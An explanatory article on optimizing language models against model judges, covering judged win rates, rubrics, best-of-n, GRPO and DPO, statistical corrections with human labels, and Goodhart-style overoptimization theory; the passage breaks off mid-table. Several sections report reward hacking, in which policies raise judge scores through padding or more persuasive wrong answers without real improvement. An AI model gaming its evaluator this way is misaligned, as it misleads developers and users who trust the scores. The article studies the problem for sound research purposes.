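# Optimizing against a model judge: how fast judged win rate separates from real quality

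## What a judged win rate is and how it becomes a target

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Developers give the judge a question and one or more answers, and it returns a score or picks the better answer. A system's judged win rate is the share of comparisons, over many questions, in which the judge prefers the system's answer to that of a fixed baseline. Developers publish this number as a measure of quality, and many also train on the judge's verdicts. Once they do, the win rate can rise because the answers improve or because the judge wrongly favors them more often. Usually both happen at once, and anyone who relies on the win rate needs to know how quickly the judge's mistakes come to account for most of the increase.

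### Scores, choices and rubrics

The simplest judge scores one output at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the number. Given the question "Why is the sky blue?" and a short paragraph on how air scatters sunlight, such a judge might return an 8. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes and can miss small differences between two answers.

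Asking the judge to choose between two answers avoids part of that problem. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and requests three examples of how this affects daily life. One assistant repeats, in slightly different words, that the money supply goes up, while the other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, prefers the fuller answer and briefly explains why. The drawback is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Comparing every system with a single baseline keeps the number of comparisons manageable.

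A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, and in the most fine-grained kind every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all of them:

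r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ), where each c is 1 if the judge ticks the criterion and 0 if not.

For a question about a sudden, severe headache, the rubric might have an Essential item (the answer urges emergency care), an Important one (it asks about other symptoms) and an Optional one (it explains possible causes). An answer that urges emergency care and explains causes but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum. Rubrics narrow what the judge has to decide, but a language model still judges each item, and an answer can satisfy them all and still be bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

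Scores and rubric totals convert into wins easily enough: the system wins a comparison when its output scores higher than the baseline's.

### From cheap evaluation to headline number

Developers began using model judges because the alternatives were poor. Human rating is slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that this works badly for open-ended tasks, where a good answer may share few words with any reference. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, which was good enough for developers who wanted to test a new version every day.

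Their MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and a judge can score the answers one at a time or compare them. AlpacaEval uses the win rate as its main score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction x, the judge gives a probability f that the evaluated model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is 100 times the average of f over all instructions. The baseline gets 50% against itself. Arena-Hard-Auto is a harder test of the same type. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) filtered 200,000 user queries down to 500 demanding prompts. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and rates its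 preference on a five-point scale. Evaluating a model costs about $20.

A judged win rate is an obvious thing to optimize because it is cheap, repeatable and tracks human preference. AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing one model, Alpaca, and became a public leaderboard. By 2024, Dubois and colleagues were describing it as a potential optimization target for open-source models. Training methods have since become more like the evaluation. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes models trained on rubric verdicts and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points on a group of benchmarks that included AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Model judges therefore supplied both the training signal and much of the evidence that training had worked.

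Rubrics are spreading because they make training possible where nobody can easily check the answer (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026). According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all major Chinese models, describe rubric-like criteria somewhere in their training or data pipelines. Companies only partly document these practices, so it is hard to tell how much of a production model's training depends on a judge.

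### How a system optimizes against a judge

The least invasive method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change, but the outputs that reach the user are selected for whatever the judge rewards, including errors.

Reinforcement learning builds the same selection into the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the training program samples a group of answers from the policy, meaning the model under optimization, and the judge scores every answer. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights so that answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues trained this way with 16 answers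 per prompt and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, only an answer's score relative to the rest of its group matters. If all 16 answers are equally good but the judge scores them differently, the update comes entirely from the judge's error.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model (a network trained to predict preferences as a number). Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind, but a model judge can also label the pairs, and far more cheaply.

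An agent can also optimize without any change to its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates updates to the underlying model from updates to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompts. It runs the system on a few tasks, collects a score and written feedback (which can include the rubric items an output failed), and has a language model propose better instructions. It keeps a new prompt if the score goes up. Even one added sentence can raise a judged win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers, but only 51.6% after they corrected for length.

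Repeated revision changes only a single output, not the model or its prompts. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it using the criticism, repeating the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. Because the same model writes and judges, its drafts are likely to contain the kinds of mistakes that its criticism misses.

### Telling improvement from exploitation

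The true win rate is the share of comparisons that a system would win if every verdict were correct by the standard the judge stands in for. Nobody can observe it directly for open-ended work, so experimenters use a gold measure, which is a better measure of quality that they keep out of the optimization. It can be an answer key, human raters or a stronger judge. The name "gold" refers to this role and doesn't guarantee that the measure is accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses a GPT-4 win rate as its gold measure, while on AlpacaEval developers may be optimizing much the same kind of number.

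A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong or worse outputs that it accepts or prefers. Optimization can exploit these errors. Judge exploitation is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in the gold measure, and the term doesn't imply intent by the model. Suppose training raises a system's judged win rate from 50% to 70%, while its win rate with human raters against the same baseline rises from 50% to 62%. Then 12 points of the judged gain are improvement and 8 are exploitation. If the judged win rate rises another 5 points and the human win rate doesn't change, the run has reached displacement, the stage at which further judged gains come mostly or wholly from exploitation. Onset is the step, sample count or round at which exploitation passes a stated threshold, so two teams using different thresholds can report different onsets for the same curve.

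Judged and true quality sometimes rise together. In *J-Zero* (2026), a self-training system whose judge trains alongside the policy gained 9.47 points over ten iterations on benchmarks with checkable answers. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric-trained policy beat one trained on plain 1-to-10 scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, but gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Their results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, are firmer evidence because the test has an answer key. The relative advantage there was up to 7%, and the rubric-trained policies also beat the model they started from. The two tests differ too much for the gap between 31% and 7% to measure how much the policy exploited the judge.

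Judged quality can also rise while true quality stays flat. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. Nearly all of the increase came from wrong answers. In one run, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which produced an unusually large number of wrong answers, so the result is little evidence of how often judged quality rises without any real improvement.

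The worst case is a rise in judged quality while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized against small reward models and tracked the score from a larger one that served as the gold measure. The gold score rose at first and then declined, while the score being optimized kept climbing. A single run can therefore improve true quality and later reduce it, and a single measurement would miss the change. Some researchers reserve "overoptimization" for this decline, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). By that definition, Zhou's model was not overoptimized, although its judge was passing almost everything and four in five answers were wrong.

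### Why "how quickly" has no single unit

Asking how quickly exploitation displaces improvement requires some measure of how much optimization has taken place, and each method comes with its own.

| Method | What changes | Usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which output the system keeps | Samples drawn per prompt |
| GRPO | The model's weights | Training steps, or KL divergence |
| DPO | The model's weights | Rounds of training, or KL divergence |
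| Prompt rewriting | The instructions | Rollouts (complete attempts at a task) |
| Repeated revision | The output itself | Rounds of revision |

KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point, seems like the natural common scale. To calculate it, we sample outputs from the optimized policy, divide each output's probability under that policy by its probability under the original, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. At 6 nats, a typical output is about 400 times as probable as it was at the start. Developers often penalize KL during training because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on.

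The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for both improvement and overoptimization. They warn against using KL to compare methods. A policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior.

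Rollout counts don't work as a common measure either. Agrawal and colleagues report that prompt rewriting outperformed GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO's 24,000. A rollout budget that is safe for one method could therefore be far too large for another, and there is no reason to expect an onset at step 200 of a training run to correspond to any particular number of revisions.

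One way around the problem is to plot the gold score against the score under optimization. When Gao and colleagues did this, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than when plotted against KL, though reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold score. Such a plot shows how much true quality improves with each further point of judged quality. But to decide when to stop a run, a developer still needs its count of steps, samples or rounds.

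## The statistics of paired comparisons and what they cannot correct

A judged win rate comes from a limited set of prompts, and another set would give a somewhat different number. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random draw from a much larger population, which makes the textbook formulas available. If every comparison is either a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is

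SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. A system that wins 55% of 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the interval runs from about 50.6% to 59.4%. That only just rules out a tie with the baseline. With MT-Bench's 80 questions the margin would be about 11 points either way, and with AlpacaEval's 805 instructions about 3.4.

Small gains therefore take many prompts to detect. Miller's sample-size formula multiplies the variance of a single score by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divides by the square of the difference to be detected. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a system wins 53% of comparisons rather than 50% needs about 2,200 prompts. With 500 prompts, the win rate has to be about 56%, so a gain of a point or two between checkpoints can't be reliably distinguished from noise.

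### Ties, shared prompts and repeated verdicts

The pairwise judge that Zheng and colleagues describe can also declare a tie. Suppose a system has 40% wins, 30% ties and 30% losses on 500 prompts. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 55%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The margin would be 4.4 points for the same win rate without ties, because ties are closer to the average score than wins or losses are. If the developer drops the ties, the win rate is 57% and the margin is 5.2 points, so two teams with identical data can publish win rates 2 points apart.

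Developers often compare two systems that have both faced the same baseline. Say the new version wins 55% and the old one 52%, on the same 500 prompts. Treating these as independent results gives a margin of 6.2 points on the 3-point difference. But some prompts are hard for both versions, and Miller's paired formula uses that fact:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across prompts. If r is 0.5, the margin falls to 4.4 points at no extra cost. The difference could still be noise.

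These formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. MT-Bench has the same problem to some degree, because its 160 answers come from only 80 conversations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluation statistics, handles groups of related questions by randomly resampling whole groups many times and recomputing the score each time.

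Several verdicts on one prompt also form a group. Arena-Hard-Auto judges each of its 500 prompts twice, swapping the order of the answers, which yields 1,000 verdicts. Counting those verdicts as independent would shrink the margin of error from 4.4 points to 3.1, even though no prompts were added. It is safer to average the two verdicts on each prompt and treat the average as one score.

Swapping the order is still worthwhile, because many judges strongly favor either the first answer or the second. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated this preference for fifteen judges. Their fitted values imply that when two answers are equally good, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the first about 80% of the time and DeepSeek-chat about 8%. When the data include both orders, the preference cancels out, and Sonnet 4.6 still found the five best of 30 answers in every trial.

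Asking the judge the same question again reduces the margin of error only slightly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, sampled at its normal level of randomness, changed 8% of its verdicts. If two calls disagree that often, the judge's randomness accounts for only about a sixth of the variance in a 55% win rate, and the rest comes from the choice of prompts. Even unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the margin only from 4.4 points to 4.0. Miller warns that turning the randomness off can turn a near coin flip on a question into a fixed answer, which moves the variance into the choice of prompts, where repeats can't reduce it.

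### From win rates to ratings

Leaderboards that compare many systems often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a strength β and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Elo points, which come from chess, express the same strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. A 55% win rate therefore corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, and the interval from 50.6% to 59.4% becomes 4 to 66 points.

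The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by more than either margin. A judge's preferences may not be transitive. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 60% of comparisons, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pairing. Ranking the systems by win rate against B puts A first and C last, while ranking them by win rate against C puts B first and A last. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the results rates the three systems equal and predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong by 10 percentage points each time.

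*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in four trios of models on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the verdicts within a trio contradicted one another on about 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23% for every trio.

Averaging over all the instructions removed the full cycles, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If the win rates were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. The two OpenAI models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo leads by 4 points when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as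 the baseline, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

Letting the judge declare ties and having it reason step by step were meant as remedies, but both increased contradictions. Allowing ties also increased position bias, while step-by-step reasoning reduced it. A full tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, worked better, raising the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. Contradictions are most common between models of similar quality, as the checkpoints of a single training run are likely to be. A later checkpoint could score higher against the fixed baseline and still lose to an earlier one head to head.

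Ratings can also hide problems in the verdicts used to calculate them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited Arena-Hard-Auto by having four judges score each comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then measured how well the five scores predicted the verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without step-by-step reasoning. The criteria were also hard to tell apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Yet after the benchmark's Bradley–Terry and Elo calculation converted the verdicts to ratings, a simple linear model explained 99.8% of the variance.

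Some of that jump is expected, since averaging over 500 prompts reduces random variation in any judge's scores. Feuer and colleagues also compared the verdicts with the judge's own criteria rather than human labels, so an unexplained verdict may still have been correct. Even so, a stable ranking is poor evidence that the judge followed its rubric.

### Why more prompts do not remove bias

Everything so far concerns noise, or inconsistency in the verdicts. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and a larger sample only lets us measure it more precisely. Suppose a system's true win rate is 50% and the judge's errors raise it to 55%. With 5,000 prompts the confidence interval is 53.6% to 56.4%, and with 50,000 it is 54.6% to 55.4%. Both intervals exclude the true rate, and the narrower one makes the developer more certain of a lead that doesn't exist.

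Comparisons alone can't reveal the bias. A 55% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.2. System A may really be better by 0.2, or it may be no better but write more elaborately, with the judge adding 0.2 for elaboration. Every verdict has the same probability in either case, so no number of verdicts can distinguish the two. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this with real judges. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons still gave them exactly zero evidence about how much of the gap was bias. Combining verdicts from both presentation orders didn't help either, because changing the order doesn't change how elaborate an answer is.

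A statistical correction for style that uses only the judge's verdicts must therefore make an assumption, usually that better answers aren't systematically longer or more elaborate. (AlpacaEval's length control adjusts for one such feature.) Xu, Zeng and colleagues built a test where this assumption was true by design. The correction made five cheap judges much better at selecting the best answers, although seven of the stronger judges made no errors even without it. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the same correction lowered the share of top summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43.

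Having the judge compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content supplied the missing information. Quality cancels out, so the comparison measures only the judge's preference for elaboration. But the evaluator has to know which feature to vary, and a policy under optimization may exploit a feature that nobody thought to test.

A judge can agree with humans often and still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with the correct verdict 85% of the time can overstate or understate a score by 15 points, because its errors may all be in the same direction. They also describe a case in which a judge ranks a series of systems in reverse order of quality. The judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. Every system gets right everything the judge gets right, and the better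 systems also get right more of the questions the judge gets wrong. Each of these additional correct answers differs from the judge's answer, so it lowers the system's score.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

To measure the bias, somebody has to find out how often the judge is wrong. Suppose human raters decide a sample of comparisons between system A and the baseline. The judge picks A in 80% of the cases where A is better and in 30% of the cases where A is worse. The second number is the false-positive rate. The judged win rate is then

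judged = 0.80 × true + 0.30 × (1 − true),

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (judged − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30).

A judged win rate of 55% therefore means a true win rate of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

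The judge in this example overstates A's true win rate when it is below 60% and understates it when it is above 60%, so a true 70% becomes a judged 65%. At a true 50%, the judged rate is 5 points too high because the judge wrongly picks A more often than it wrongly picks the baseline. If it made both mistakes at the same 20% rate, they would cancel and the judged rate would also be 50%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The denominator, 0.50 here, is the judge's rate of correct picks for A minus its false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. Dividing by it doubles any error in the judged rate, and the error rates are themselves estimates. With 500 judged comparisons and 200 human labels, the latter split evenly between wins and losses for A, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 50% a margin of error of about 15 points. Two hundred human verdicts on a random sample,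 without the judge, would give a margin of 7 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better than human labels alone. For a system with a 50% win rate, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be correct about 85% of the time, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

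Lee and colleagues tested the correction by estimating the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a random tenth of the human-labeled pairs to measure the judge's errors and the rest as the test set. Over 100 random splits for each model, the 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, so the correction worked as intended. But in each trial both sets came from the same pool of comparisons, and nobody had optimized these older models against this judge.

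### What optimization does to the correction

Now suppose the developer trains system A against the judge. A's answers get no better, so its true win rate stays at 50%. But its losing answers become more persuasive, and the judge now picks A in 50% of the cases where A is worse, up from 30%. The judged win rate rises from 55% to 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 65%, entirely because of judge exploitation. The old correction, which still uses the 30% figure, gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.50, or 70%. This increases the false gain from 10 points to 20.

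The false-positive rate can rise even if the judge doesn't change. For example, if the judge wrongly accepts 20% of plain losing answers and 50% of padded ones, and a third of A's losing answers are padded at first, the rate is the original 30%. If training then teaches the policy to pad every answer, the rate rises to 50%. It rose by even more in one of Zhou's runs on grade-school mathematics.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the share of good answers differs between the evaluated and labeled outputs, provided that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers stay the same. Optimization against the judge violates that condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an estimate that can use separate error rates for different regions of the output space. In the padding example, sorting the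 old labels into plain and padded answers would give the right result, but it would not help if the policy discovered a trick that was absent from the labeled sample.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use human labels. The evaluator takes the judge's average verdict on a large unlabeled set and adds the average difference between human and judge on a small labeled one:

estimate = (average judge verdict on N comparisons) + (average of human − judge on n labeled comparisons).

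In the example, the judge's 55% is 5 points above the human figure on the original outputs, so the evaluator subtracts 5 points. The labeled comparisons have to resemble the unlabeled ones here too.

| Estimate of A's win rate | Before optimization | After, with old labels | After, with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged rate, uncorrected | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Misclassification correction | 50% | 70% | 50% |
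| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| True rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Old labels cause less error in prediction-powered inference because it subtracts a fixed amount without dividing by J, but the estimate is still 10 points too high. Both methods are correct on average with fresh labels, which are human judgments of the optimized system's own outputs. If training continues, these labels also go out of date.

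Reusing labels can fail badly even without optimization. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of rates couldn't fit both. When Fiedler used separate labels for each model, a refined version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

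Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference. In the worked example, J falls from 0.50 to 0.30 during training, which a fresh sample of reasonable size would reveal. But a shared correction can mislead even when the measured difference in J is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

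### How many labels a judge can save

If every optimized system needs its own human labels, the judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces their number. Dorner and colleagues show that there is a limit. They consider all methods that give an unbiased estimate from a random labeled sample and any number of judge verdicts. The best of these is a weighted form of prediction-powered inference, and it makes each label worth at most

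1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Unlimited verdicts from the judge can't raise this figure.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, so the judge can save at most half the labels. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also wrong on 100. At best, the judge rejects all 100 of the model's wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all correct answers that it also rejects. Half of its rejections are then false. The squared correlation is 0.44, and 500 labels combined with the judge give the same precision as 900 labels alone, a factor of 1.8. As both the model and the judge become more accurate, this factor approaches two but never exceeds it.

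The theorem doesn't directly cover a win rate near 50%, because a useful judge agrees with humans more often than that, but the gains there are similar. For a system at 50%, a judge with evenly balanced errors and 85% agreement, the level that Dorner and colleagues cite for MT-Bench, makes each human label worth 1.96 labels used without the judge. When they measured this factor on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, it was below two for all six models. They found larger gains mainly where a strong judge evaluated a much weaker model, or where grading a task is much easier than doing it.

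Optimization reduces even these savings. In the worked example, the judge starts with 75% agreement, and 200 fresh labels are as informative as about 268 would be without it. Once the judge's false-positive rate has risen to 50%, the 200 labels are as informative as about 222.

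## Theory: what happens when a flawed score is maximized

Fresh labels measure a judge's errors on one version of a system. To predict how those errors grow as optimization continues, we need a model of where they come from. The simplest one treats the judge's score as the output's true quality plus an error:

judge score = quality + error.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score, which is quality plus error, then has variance 2. If we draw 16 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, the winning score averages about 2.50, because the largest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, and 1.77 × √2 is about 2.50. The winner's quality averages only 1.25. The rest of its score is error, because an output can score highest by being good or by being overrated, and the two contribute equally when their variances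 are equal.

Half of the judged gain is real at any n. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule:

quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error had four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the gain would be real, and that fraction would again be the same at every n. Under this model, true quality keeps rising as long as the score does.

| Samples (n) | KL, at most (nats) | Judged gain | True gain | Judged win rate | True win rate |
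|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 80% | 71% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 99.9% | 97% |

The win rates, which compare the selected output with an ordinary one from the same policy, make the judge look better than the scores do. At n = 16, the judged win rate is 94% and the true win rate is 83%, so three quarters of the gain over 50% is real. Because no win rate can exceed 100%, the two rates converge at large n even though the error in the winning score keeps growing.

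The rule for accepting a change matters too. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same model to systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep whatever scores best. Suppose a change lowers quality by 1 point and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. It will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 points on average. If most proposals are harmful, a loop that accepts every apparent improvement will accept many harmful ones.

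### How far best-of-n moves a policy

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n, long treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long free-form answers. The paper also shows that the judged win rate of best-of-n against the original policy can't exceed n/(n + 1), which is where the 94% for 16 samples comes from.

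In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the KL bound to more realistic conditions and derived a limit on the gain itself. If the original policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no method can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² × KL). In the example above, best-of-16 gains 2.50, close to the limit of 2.71 at 1.84 nats. This limit helps explain why researchers often plot results against the square root of KL.

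### What breaks the constant share

A negative correlation between error and quality can make quality fall as the judged score rises, but only if the error also varies more than quality does. When the two have equal variances, half of the judged gain is still real, though both gains are smaller than they would be without the correlation. With an error standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6, quality falls by about 0.08 points for each point of judged gain, starting with the second sample. This could happen if a judge strongly favors a confident tone and weaker answers tend to be more confident.

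Even so, the share stays the same at every n, so this kind of correlation can't explain a run that first improves and then gets worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a judge whose errors can explain such a run. The judge scores outputs correctly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from average, and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the judge looks unbiased. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. For those that score above 4, the average drops to 0.32, because nearly all scores that high belong to middling outputs with large errors.

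Heavy tails cause a different problem. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, stricter selection raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. When the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the selected outputs eventually returns to where it started. An extreme score then almost always comes from one extreme error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With still heavier tails, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization makes the true outcome worse.

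A penalty on KL doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 in one output in 10,000 gives the same gain with a KL of only about 0.002 nats. The rest of the policy's outputs are no better than before.

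Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. When Starling 7B-alpha, the larger of the two, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normal. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its outputs would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

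Scores from 1 to 10 and win-or-loss verdicts have a maximum, which rules out unlimited errors. But a bounded score can still mislead badly, as a small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A policy has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
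| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

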